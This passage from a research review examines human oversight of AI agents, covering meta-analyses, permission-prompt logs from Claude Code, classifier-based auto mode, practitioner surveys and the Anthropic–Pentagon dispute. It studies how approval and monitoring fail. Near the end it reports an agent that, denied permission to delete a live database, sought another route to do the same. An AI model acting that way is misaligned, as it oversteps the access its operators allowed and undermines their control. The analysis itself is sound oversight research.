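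|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and co-authors suggest, but did not test, that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the machine. The results for the bird pictures fit this hypothesis.

In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person saw the AI's suggestion and then made the final decision, so the person could replace a correct answer with a wrong one. If instead a command runs only when both the classifier and the user allow it, the user cannot let through anything the classifier has blocked. The worst she can do is waste time by refusing harmless commands. The losses in the analysis are therefore a better argument against letting people overrule a more accurate AI than against giving them an additional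 veto.

These results are partly dated, since most of the AI systems in the experiments were not generative. The results were already changing by 2022 and 2023. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and co-authors found no overall gain or loss in studies from those two years.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. People with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53). Even though the AI had improved, they still did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35).

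There are reasons to be careful with the −0.35. It comes from only 171 comparisons, because few experiments measured the AI alone, and the results differed widely between studies. Picking the better of two measured scores also favours whichever was lucky, which makes the standard a little too hard to beat. An organisation must choose between a person and a machine before it knows which will do better. AI agents also carried out the whole review, from searching for papers to extracting the numbers, and the researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each of three stages. They regard this as a sanity check and call for larger, independent checks.

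A reviewer who slightly lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if she stops one ruinous error a year. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding forms of effective oversight: the human takes over when the system fails, the human detects the system's errors, and the human and the system perform better together than either could alone. The meta-analyses test only the third form.

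In the 2026 analysis, people and AI did better together when they divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. Explanations from the AI were associated with larger gains over people alone, whereas the 2024 analysis had found no such benefit. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* re-examines the papers behind the 2024 analysis and offers a possible reason. Explanations were associated with gains when participants also learned whether their decisions had been right, and with losses when they did not. This explanation is tentative because the studies also differed in other ways. Lack of feedback is nonetheless a plausible problem for permission prompts, since a user who wrongly approves a command may find out days later or not at all.

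### Do reviewers correct discrimination?

Supporters of human oversight also expect people to notice when a machine treats a group unfairly. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, tested this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Most of the researchers work at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

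The researchers first recruited 528 members of the public as applicants. The applicants added up numbers for five minutes, which stood in for doing a job, and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals then looked at 12 pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. About a third decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" AI whose inputs included gender and nationality, and which favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" AI that used neither. The researchers told the professionals who had advice which kind of AI it came from, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

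The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the generic AI, which was discriminatory. Without AI, they had favoured women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians.

However, the participants often overruled the AI. Even when its overall grades clearly favoured one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Gaudeul and colleagues describe this as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. People can therefore overrule an AI often and still let its discriminatory bias affect their choices. The participants also had their own biases: Germans tended to prefer German applicants and Italians to prefer Italian ones, and these preferences affected their choices about as much with either AI as without one.

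The payments make the result harder to interpret. The professionals earned more if the applicant they chose had added more numbers correctly or paid back more of the loan, but nothing for being fair. The generic model was also the more accurate of the two in the researchers' own tests, at about 91% against 84.5% for hiring, so ignoring it could cost a participant money. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, people said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. The experiment shows what happens when fairness isn't part of the reviewer's job, which is probably common, but not how well reviewers would do if they were asked and paid to find discrimination.

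Discrimination is also hard to see one decision at a time. Choosing a German man over an Italian woman may be reasonable in a single case, and the unfairness appears only when the same choice recurs across many cases. Gaube and colleagues therefore distinguish real-time oversight of single outputs from systemic oversight, in which someone looks for patterns across many decisions. The EU Policy Lab's summary of the experiment, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), similarly recommends an integrated system to address human and AI biases, because human oversight alone isn't enough.

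How the reviewer gives an answer may also matter. The professionals had to choose between two applicants, so they couldn't just confirm the machine's output. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* describes RisCanvi, a program in Catalonia that predicts whether prisoners will reoffend. Its users see the program's assessment first, then press one button to confirm it or another to change it. They agree with it 96.8% of the time. That is far higher than the 55% in the hiring and lending experiment, but the tasks and people also differ, so the gap is only weak evidence that the design encourages agreement.

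In a 2026 study of gender bias in recruiting, summarised by the research group NERDS, Mesut Kaya and Toine Bogers note that few experiments have directly compared the fairness of people, AI and the two together. A finding about hiring and lending in two countries shouldn't be generalised to judges or doctors.

### Wanting a say, and what it costs

People may want a human in the loop for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Sele and Chugunova (*Putting a human in the loop*, 2024) studied whether people are more willing to use an algorithm when they can adjust its predictions, and whether their adjustments improve those predictions. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, predicted how American high school students had done in a maths test. For each student, they saw a short profile and an estimate from either a statistical model or another person.

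Participants could choose whether the estimate came from the model or the other person. They knew that the two were about equally accurate, and the researchers had selected nearly identical estimates. One group had to accept the estimate as it stood, while the other could change it.

Even participants who had to accept the algorithm's output unchanged chose to use it 66% of the time. This rose to 73% among those who could change the output, who were also more confident in their predictions (48 out of 100, compared with 41).

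The confidence was misplaced, since predictions that participants could adjust were off by 18.0 percentiles on average, compared with 17.4 for those they had to accept. Participants changed 64% of the estimates that were fairly close to the truth, but only 60% of the quarter furthest from it. They also made smaller corrections to large errors than to small ones.

This happened because the participants had only the information that the model had. If a student from a poor family who had taken no advanced courses ranked near the top of the country, nothing in the profile would have revealed it to the participants or the model. A reviewer in that position can't tell the bad estimates from the good ones, and mostly adds noise. A teacher who had taught the student might have done much better. The result supports checks by people who know something the model doesn't, and counts against checks by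 strangers who see only the same data.

The average error was only about 3% larger. A company that wants its staff to use a good algorithm might accept this, since participants would have ignored the algorithm more often if they'd had no say. But participants received no feedback on their accuracy, so they didn't know about the extra error. The experiment therefore can't show that they would have accepted it knowingly.

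Sele and Chugunova's experiment also offers little support for the idea that people simply prefer human judgment. When the human and the machine were equally accurate, most participants chose the machine. Yet when asked whether a human should monitor algorithms that make important decisions about people, participants gave an average answer of 75 on a scale from 0 (never) to 100 (always), and over 30% answered 100. These findings are compatible, since someone can use a program to guess a stranger's test score and still want a person to monitor the program that decides their own parole.

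The participants were users of the algorithm, not people affected by it. A benefits claimant might care more about whether an official will listen to her than about whether the official can adjust a prediction. An experiment on perceived fairness would have to put participants in the claimant's place, hold the accuracy and the outcome constant, and vary only who decides. Sele and Chugunova's experiment was not designed to do this, and its sample of 292 mostly young people in Switzerland is a narrow base for general claims about what the public accepts.

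### Where experiments stop

Suppose a later experiment repeats the tester study, except that half of the testers learn that their names will be on every approval and that they will have to explain any damage. Those testers might refuse 40% of the dangerous commands instead of 14%. That would be a useful discovery about attention, but it would not establish that the testers were answerable for the commands they missed, because that depends on whether they met the conditions for fair blame. Researchers can measure some of those conditions, but deciding what follows when they hold requires a law, a contract or a moral argument.

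Similarly, surveys of people's preferences can't show that anyone has a right to a human decision. If 90% of people wanted a human to decide parole even when a machine was equally accurate, a government would have a good reason to take notice, since people may not obey or trust a system they reject. But a majority can want something nobody has a right to, and a prisoner may have a right that nearly everyone else would deny him. To show that he is owed a human decision, someone would still have to defend an argument such as the one from dignity.

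## Usage records: what people in the loop do

The logs of a product in daily use record how people behave when they are doing their own work rather than taking part in a paid study. Unlike an experiment with planted errors, they cannot be used to calculate a catch rate, because nobody has marked which commands were wrong. The most detailed published figures are about Claude Code. Anthropic collected them, chose which ones to publish, and benefits when customers leave its agent running for longer.

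### Approving commands, rejecting plans

In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission prompts. In August, it reported 97% without explaining the rise. The agent may have proposed fewer bad commands, users may have grown less careful, or the two counts may have covered different groups of users.

Anthropic takes the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex. They may well do so, but the approval rate can't establish it. With e, d and f as in the earlier calculation (the share of actions that are wrong, the catch rate, and the share of correct actions refused), a reviewer refuses this share of all requests:

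e·d + (1 − e)·f.

The planted commands are much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because a perfect reviewer and a poor one can refuse the same share of requests. If 3% of actions are wrong, a reviewer who stops all of those and nothing else refuses 3% of requests. If 2% are wrong, a reviewer who catches only 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's paid testers did, and turns down about 2.8% of the correct actions also refuses 3%.

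Claude Code can also write a plan for the user to approve before it edits any code. Users reject 39% of these plans, so they don't approve everything they are shown. But commands and plans differ in too many ways for this to be a good test of attention. A plan is in ordinary language, covers the whole task, and arrives when the user expects it. Rejecting it is also the normal way to ask for a better draft, and the option is labelled "No, keep planning". Many of the rejected plans were presumably safe but not what the user wanted, which makes plans a sensible place to ask for approval.

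The 97% approval rate also leaves out prompts that users have turned off. In June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had a standing rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and many of these rules were very broad. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. Some of those users may have been working in an isolated environment where mistakes do little harm. Even so, users' decisions to turn prompts off are more direct evidence than the approval rate that they find the prompts not worth their time.

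Someone who approves commands at a glance may still read the finished code line by line. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) cites interviews in which developers described four ways of overseeing an agent: setting limits beforehand, planning with it, watching it work, and reviewing the result. Permission logs record little of this oversight. But reviewing the code later is no substitute for checking commands, because a command's effects may never appear in the code, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out. For example, a command might delete a branch on a server. Researchers know little about whether developers who review code carefully also look closely at the actions an agent asks to take.

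### From approving to interrupting

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from the interface other companies use to build on Anthropic's models. At that time, Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 previous sessions let it run with full automatic approval in roughly 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with 750 sessions.

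Experienced users also interrupted Claude Code more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with about 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude Code starts working to when it stops. Anthropic concludes that people keep overseeing the agent as they gain experience, but move from approving each action to watching and stepping in. In the terms used earlier, they move from in the loop to on the loop.

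This shift may partly reflect which users remain in the sample. The comparison covers only accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the start. The interruption rate may also be higher partly because interruptions replace refusals. A user who approves each command can refuse one she objects to, but with automatic approval she can only interrupt.

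People also interrupt agents for reasons other than catching an error. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, which Claude sorted by reason, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%). Another 17% came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7% when users had received enough help to continue by themselves. Some of the corrections may have prevented serious damage, but the categories don't show how many.

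The agent also stopped on its own. On complex tasks, it asked for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and more than twice as often as on the simplest tasks. Its most common reason for stopping was to offer a choice between approaches (35% of stops), while 11% of stops were to get approval or confirmation before acting. Asking when the agent detects its own uncertainty takes far less of a person's time than a prompt for every command. Anthropic cautions that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moments. Such questions also would not catch a mistake the agent is confident about, such as misreading "clean up old branches".

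Among the other companies' agents, people were less involved in harder work. They were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes detected human involvement where there was none.

Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* reports data on Claude Code from outside Anthropic, collected by a company that sells software analytics. It classes supervision as low when a person is active for at most 30% of a turn. Supervision was low in 9% of turns among the shortest 90%, and in 83% among the longest 0.1%. The difference is partly due to the definitions, because a turn ends when a person types something and so can become long only if nobody does. Long turns also may not involve much unsupervised work. In one case the agent ran for more than three hours because it was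 waiting for an automated build and test process to finish.

Anthropic argues, based on its own study, that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The study is reasonable evidence that experienced users dislike working that way. But it didn't compare the harm done with and without approval, so it can't show that the way they prefer to work is as safe as approving every action.

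### Automatic checking becomes the default

In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced it on 24 March as a research preview, and it became available to all users on 10 July. From 14 August, new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen otherwise. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other Claude apps would do the same a week later on those plans. According to *Choose a permission mode*, part of Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code, interactive sessions in a terminal or the code editor VS Code now start in auto mode on every plan. Sessions at organisations that use the configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, still start in manual mode.

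Some decisions still go to a person. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue, and the user can review the blocked action and approve it. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval. It also asks when a rule set by users or their organisations requires it, and the first time the agent tries to read files outside the project. If there is nobody to ask, as may happen in an unattended run, the blocked action doesn't run and the agent carries on with the rest of its work.

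Auto mode therefore shows people fewer and more unusual requests, which should help with approval fatigue. But it also nudges the agent to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions, unless the user's instructions depend on them. In February, Anthropic called the agent's own stops an important kind of oversight. The new default may reduce those stops as well as the requests, and Anthropic has not published figures on whether it does.

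Those questions matter because the classifier is weakest at judging what the user meant. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 real agent actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and it missed 17% of them. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%, and Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. A user who read the request could have corrected that mistake at once. In the same tests, the classifier wrongly blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees.

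In March, Anthropic described auto mode as no replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure, and in August it still advised users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. Customers are using these systems, so a mistake there does immediate damage. Users have to remember this advice, because a session that starts in auto mode stays in it when the work moves to a production database, unless somebody has set a rule or changes the mode.

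### Harm in flagged sessions

Anthropic also compared the two modes in real use, using sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review and whose account holders had agreed to let it use their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Of the manually approved sessions, 6.3% contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested and that rated 7 out of 10 or higher for severity, a level that includes deleting rows from a production database. In auto mode the share was 2.4%, and it was also lower at every other severity level tested.

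Manual approval did not prevent serious harm in these sessions. It is less certain whether auto mode prevented more of it, because auto mode was opt-in at the time and users chose their own mode. Anthropic was advising people to review high-stakes work by hand. If they took that advice, the manual sessions would have included more work on production systems, where production-level harm is possible. Other differences could favour manual approval. For instance, people may have used auto mode for longer tasks, which give an agent more opportunities to do harm.

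The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, and Anthropic doesn't report how many sessions it flagged in each mode. In the following invented example, serious harm is equally common in both modes and the safety systems flag every harmful session.

| | Manual approval | Auto mode |
|---|---|---|
| All sessions | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Sessions with serious unrequested harm | 63 | 63 |
| Flagged sessions | 1,000 | 2,625 |
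| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

The whole gap could arise because the systems flag more harmless sessions in auto mode. Nothing suggests that this happened, but the published figures don't rule it out. The tester study avoids both problems because every tester and the classifier judged the same commands, so it is the stronger evidence that the classifier catches more. The flagged sessions add some reassurance that the result isn't limited to a test environment. A better comparison would randomly assign users to a mode and count serious harm across all sessions.

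### What the reviewing costs

Anthropic argues for the change on grounds of time as well as safety. Vorwerck (2026), writing for the company in *Running auto mode in production*, says that human oversight becomes the bottleneck once sessions last for hours or several run in parallel. Anthropic's own staff seem to have reached that point. According to Inc. Russia, reporting on Anthropic's study of its workforce, agents spent 80% of the time in Claude sessions waiting for a person to respond. The share of interactive sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10% to 22%, and even a non-technical employee would have needed half the working day to read everything their agents produced. An idle agent costs little, so the 80% mainly measures delay. The reading time is the more serious burden, and few people can be reading that much.

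McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off* estimates that human oversight often makes up 70 to 75% of the variable costs of a bank's AI customer service agent. Model providers' charges for tokens make up 20 to 25%. Variable costs exclude fixed expenses such as infrastructure and the data scientists who maintain the agent, so oversight is a smaller share of the total. McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on such projects, doesn't explain how it arrived at the figures.

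Oversight costs this much even when people review only a minority of cases. McKinsey would expect risk specialists and other experts to review 10 to 20% of runs by an agent that helps to open accounts for new customers. If the customer service agent has a similar review rate of 15%, and its average run costs $1 in variable expenses, including 72.5 cents for oversight, each reviewed run requires about $4.83 of human time. Reviewing every run at that price would raise the average cost to about $5.11. The true increase might be smaller, because the cases that experts now review are probably the difficult ones.

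Human review can be worthwhile even when it makes up a high share of the cost. In McKinsey's illustrative example of opening a bank account, two to four teams of people oversee the agents, and the cost per customer still falls from about $50–150 to $10–30. Because tokens are cheap, any human work looks expensive by comparison. Whether the review is worth its cost depends on the losses it prevents, and McKinsey gives no figure for those. McKinsey expects less oversight to be needed as agents become more reliable, and where a process is highly deterministic or has few compliance requirements. Compliance is a separate reason for oversight, and more accurate agents wouldn't necessarily remove it.

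### What survives a move from approving to monitoring

On operational grounds, the records support asking people about plans and unusual actions instead of every command. Someone who monitors an agent can stop it when it has taken the wrong approach, before most of the damage is done. But she cannot stop a command that finishes in a fraction of a second, and if she seldom has to intervene, she may lose the skill to do it well. In Anthropic's February data from other companies' agents, 0.8% of actions seemed irreversible. At that rate, an agent that takes 1,000 actions takes eight that nobody can undo, and a person or a program needs to check those before they run.

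Accountability changes more in auto mode. With manual approval, the log records a person's decision on each command that prompted a request. In auto mode, the classifier makes most of those decisions, and the user can answer only for giving the agent the task and letting it run. It may be fairer to blame her for that than for approving a command by reflex, provided that she chose auto mode. Until August 2026, users had to switch it on. New users now get it by default with a one-time notice, so Anthropic bears more of the responsibility for that choice, as does an employer who could have turned it off.

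Some organisations will want a named approver anyway. Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB argues in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed* (The Business Times) that a bank may need a checkpoint for audit or accountability even if people rarely intervene there. In that case, a low refusal rate is not a reason to remove the checkpoint. The approver still needs enough time and information to be fairly held responsible for what she signs, and an approval rate of 97% doesn't show whether she has them.

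The logs of a coding tool contain few decisions that anyone would reserve for people on principle, so they provide almost no evidence about the values ground. But moving from approvals to monitoring would matter a great deal on that ground. If a person ought to decide a claim for unemployment benefit, it isn't enough for an official to watch a system issue rulings and be able to stop any of them, because however attentive she is, she hasn't decided the case herself. Monitoring does preserve the kind of human control that Anthropic asks for in its constitution, and it may serve that purpose better than approvals, because a pattern of bad behaviour is easier to see across thousands of sessions than in one command at a time.

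## What practitioners and companies say

Builders and sellers of AI systems explain why they want human approval in surveys, interviews, manuals and public statements. Usage logs show only what people approve. Most of the reasons given are operational, because the output is sometimes wrong and nobody can yet reliably tell when. Accountability comes up mostly in regulated industries and, more surprisingly, among companies that want fewer approvals. Few builders or sellers say that a person should make a decision as a matter of principle.

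### What builders report

For *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build AI agents and focused on the 86 whose systems were in production or on trial with real users. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 such systems. The research ran from April to November 2025, so the figures describe agents built on older models.

Of the 60 systems whose builders answered the question, 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% take fewer than five. In interviews, teams said they limit the steps because the problems are complex, the agents' planning is non-deterministic, and responses need to be quick. Fewer errors can accumulate when an agent takes fewer steps between interventions.

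People also do most of the checking. In 74% of systems, experts, operators or users judge whether the output is correct, while 52% use a language model as a judge, usually alongside people. Only 31 builders answered this question, so even if they were a random sample, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 86%. The 74% also includes checks during development, so it overestimates how many systems wait for approval before they act.

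In a survey by Pan and colleagues, 38% of agent builders chose core technical performance, which covers reliability, robustness and scalability, as their main difficulty. Another 17% chose compliance and 3% chose governance. These figures support the operational ground less than they appear to, because Pan and colleagues asked what makes agents hard to develop, not why a person is in the loop. A bank might insist on a named approver but not see this as a difficulty because it can find one easily. The survey's participants also came largely from professional networks and technical events, and lawyers at the same companies might have ranked the difficulties differently.

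How teams use their reviewers is better evidence of what the reviewers are for. Some of the interviewed teams, including one whose agent helps clinicians obtain approval from insurers, have a language model score its confidence in each output. Experts then review the low-confidence cases and a random sample of the others. This is a sensible way to find errors, but it does not ensure that a person decides every case, since many outputs take effect without review.

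Pan and colleagues suggest that keeping a human in the loop may last as a deliberate design principle even after the technology improves. They attribute its present use to the scarcity of good automated tests and the specialist knowledge that agents' work requires. Both reasons are operational, and better tests or better-informed agents would weaken them.

### Releasing the human gradually

For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026, in fields including telecommunications, defence, banking and aviation. Nearly all described a human in the loop as the current default, and many expected people to move from in the loop to on the loop. A development lead in aviation described the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but nobody knows which ones are wrong.

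An engineering consultant who works on underwater vehicles for energy companies wants humans in the loop at the start, and would "incrementally release the human" as confidence in a system grows. He had seen a team give a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without first repeating its controlled tests. After the third obstacle, the vehicle went off course and triggered its emergency shutdown. He blamed the skipped tests and still thought the autonomy was achievable.

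It is less clear how much evidence is enough to justify confidence. A software architect in the same study works on driver assistance systems with a target of 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or one in 100 million hours. A thousand cars running day and night would take over 11 years to accumulate that many hours. They would have to run about three times as long without a failure to show with 95% confidence that the failure rate was no higher than the target. The architect said his field lacks the tools and methods to give such assurance. In practice, a company may remove human supervision for a weaker reason, such as a year without a serious accident.

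Other interviewees work under rules that do not depend on confidence. One bank requires a human in the loop for all its AI systems, whatever their error rates. This suggests a concern with accountability or regulation, although a bank that cannot measure each system's errors might adopt the same rule as a precaution. An architect in defence surveillance said that national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions, and that the law, not the technology, prevents more autonomy. He expected the law to change quickly in an active conflict. If he is right, a legal requirement may last no longer than one based on reliability.

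In Bosch and colleagues' discussion of human oversight, the interviewees' reasons for it concern confidence, company policy and law. None describes review as something owed to the people a decision affects. A practitioner in educational technology comes closest to an ethical commitment by treating human oversight as a defining feature of a trustworthy system, alongside robustness, repeatability and reliability. By that definition, no unsupervised system could be trustworthy, however few errors it made. Yet this practitioner also expects people to move from approving to monitoring. The study's 18 interviewees were chosen for variety, so it shows which views exist but not how common they are.

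### The reasons in a product manual

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, sells tools for building agents that can pause for approval. Its developer guide, *Human-in-the-loop patterns*, lists four reasons for using such patterns. The last two columns of the table are an interpretation.

| Reason | Cloudflare's explanation | Ground | If the agent never erred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance | Regulations may require human approval | Depends on the regulation | Remains until the rule changes |
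| Safety | Payments, deletions and messages to outsiders need oversight | Operational | Largely disappears |
| Quality | People catch errors that AI might miss | Operational | Disappears |
| Trust | Users feel more confident when they can approve critical actions | None by itself | May remain |

Compliance is a good reason for a company to add an approval step, but the underlying reason depends on what the lawmaker wanted, which may have been fewer errors, someone to answer for them, or a human decision for its own sake. Trust is harder to classify. Users may feel more confident because the approvals protect them, or merely because someone asked them. If approval only reassures people, something else that reassures them could replace the approver. In the Zurich experiment on adjustable predictions, participants who could change an estimate were more confident in predictions that were slightly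 worse.

Accountability isn't on the list, but the guide's sample program partly provides for it. An expense claim waits up to seven days for approval. The program can send a reminder after four hours and refer the claim to a manager after 24. It records who approved the claim and when. However, it gives every approval the same reason, "Expense approved", while a reviewer who rejects a claim can supply a reason. An auditor could find out who approved a doubtful payment, but not why. This is demonstration code, and developers can easily add a field for the approver's reasons. Cloudflare has an obvious interest in listing every reason a customer might have for using its approval feature.

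### Anthropic's two refusals

Anthropic's dispute with the US Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, is unusually informative because the company refused two uses of its models on different grounds. Harris and Cho recount in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that it was one of four American AI companies that signed contracts with the department in July 2025, each worth up to $200 million. By February 2026 the two sides disagreed over the terms. The department wanted to use the models for any lawful purpose, and Anthropic wanted to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons.

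Anthropic's chief executive defended both exclusions on 26 February in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He called mass domestic surveillance "incompatible with democratic values". The government can already buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI could combine them into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He argued that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up with AI.

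He made a different argument about fully autonomous weapons, which he defined as those that select and engage targets with no human in the loop. He allowed that they "may prove critical for our national defense", but wrote that today's AI systems are "simply not reliable enough". Anthropic had offered to work with the department on research to make them more reliable, and by his account the department had not accepted.

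The refusal to supply fully autonomous weapons therefore rests on the operational ground, and it could lapse if the systems improved. The offer of joint research fits this reading, since a company that thought such weapons wrong in themselves would be unlikely to help improve them. Amodei added that without proper oversight the weapons could not be relied on to show the critical judgment of trained troops, and that the necessary guardrails "don't exist today", which are also claims about the present state of the technology. He did not argue, as some philosophers do, that a machine should never decide to kill, no matter how good its decisions are.

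He also gave no figure for how reliable the systems would need to be. The department could not tell from his statement which test results would lead Anthropic to drop its refusal, and Anthropic could keep or drop it as systems improved without contradicting itself.

Better technology would make surveillance more objectionable, since a more accurate system would assemble a more complete picture of each person. But the objection to surveillance does not support keeping a human in the loop, because the government would still be watching everyone even if an official approved every profile. Amodei's appeal to values is about what the state should not do at all, whoever makes the decision. Only the part of his statement about weapons supports human control of individual decisions, and that part rests on reliability.

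### The department's reply

According to Amodei, the department threatened to remove Anthropic from its systems, to label it a supply-chain risk, and to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to drop its safeguards. He pointed out that the last two threats conflict, since the first implies that Claude is a danger and the second that it is essential. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation, which he made formal on 3 March.

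Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, was still defending the designation on CNBC on 20 November. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic's terms rule out battlefield management and weapons development. He argued that because the department's suppliers develop weapons, a product they cannot use for that work is a supply chain risk. The restrictions Michael described are much broader than the two in Amodei's statement, in which Amodei mentions that the department was already using Claude for operational planning. The two sides therefore disagree about what Anthropic had forbidden and whether it should have done so.

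In court, the department raised its own operational concern, that people might die if the model refused to cooperate during an active operation. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the government's evidence included a case in which Claude turned down questions from an agency's researchers, and an objection by Anthropic that a possible operation would breach its terms of use. Both sides appealed to reliability, but Anthropic was worried about a system that would make bad decisions with nobody to stop it, while the department was worried about one that would disobey. A model that refused an order to fire on civilians would be better by Anthropic's measure but might still count as unreliable by the department's.

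The demand for any lawful use also raised the question of whether the government or its supplier should set the limits. Amodei accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. He claimed only that Anthropic had the right to decide what it would knowingly supply. The demand does not show that the department planned to take people out of the loop, since it could have wanted the freedom to decide that for itself.

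Each side has so far won once in court. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026) reports that in August a federal judge in California found one designation to be "unlawful retaliation". Hegseth had made a second designation under a different law, and on 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld it by two votes to one because it read that law as covering a risk even where the supplier had no hostile intent. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, 2026) notes that the court relied partly on refusals by the model that Anthropic had since resolved.

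Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to reconsider. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request and warned that the ruling could discourage AI developers from adopting safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. The request was still pending two days later, and Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court was likely to grant it. In the meantime, the department can keep Claude out of its supply chain. Neither ruling settled whether current AI is reliable enough to control a weapon.

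### An engineer against constant approval

Eric Brandwine, a vice president and distinguished engineer at Amazon Security, argues against human approval on operational grounds. He told the technology news site The Register in June that people "are not terribly consistent" (Lyons, 2026, *Why Amazon hates 'human-in-the-loop' AI governance*). He said someone who repeatedly approves an agent's actions will do a good job at first, then an acceptable one, and "pretty quickly they'll be doing a poor job". He compares this with emergency rooms, where staff who have heard too many false alarms stop responding to the monitors. He would keep human approval only "where you absolutely need it".

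The study of Claude Code's permission prompts partly supports Brandwine, since testers refused fewer of the dangerous commands late in a session. But they approved most of the early ones too, so he may overestimate how careful people are at the start. His comparison with hospital alarms is also imperfect. A nurse who ignores an alarm leaves the patient without help, but a command does not run unless the user approves it, so the danger is that users approve it without reading the prompt.

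In IT Brew's *Will humans always be in the loop?* (2026), Francis deSouza of Google Cloud argues that people are too slow to approve each defensive step when AI agents attack a network. Emma Smith, Vodafone's head of information security, says that a human in the loop is no long-term solution, "certainly on scaled operations". Shorter shifts might help with the inattention that worries Brandwine, but they would not speed up approval, and asking reviewers to read more carefully would slow it down.

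In the 2026 programme of the security conference fwd:cloudsec, one speaker still calls human review "not inherently a bad solution", but warns that people are prone to doing very stupid things. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports that, after a series of outages, Amazon began requiring a senior engineer to approve AI-assisted code changes by less senior colleagues. Both the speaker and Amazon treat review as a way to prevent failures.

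The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention* describes Brandwine's alternative, "accountability end to end". Every agent at Amazon has its own identity, so the logs distinguish what an agent did on someone's behalf from what that person did. Whoever deploys an agent has to answer for an outage, even one caused by a script that the agent wrote and ran by itself. Fixed rules prohibit destructive actions, each agent has a maximum set of permissions, and the system narrows these further for each task. Brandwine thus drops most human approvals for operational reasons but still holds a person accountable. IBM takes a similar position, calling for human accountability at every stage of AI development and warning that a human in the loop can amount to "liability laundering".

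Whether it is fair to hold the deployer responsible depends on who controls the agent's permissions. Brandwine describes an agent that was supposed to upgrade a database but kept trying to delete and recreate it. When told it lacked permission, it looked for another way to do the same thing. Explaining that the deletion would disrupt a live system worked much better. An employee who gives such an agent broad access has taken a foreseeable risk. If a security team chose the permissions and the employee could not change them, the team should answer for at least part of the damage.

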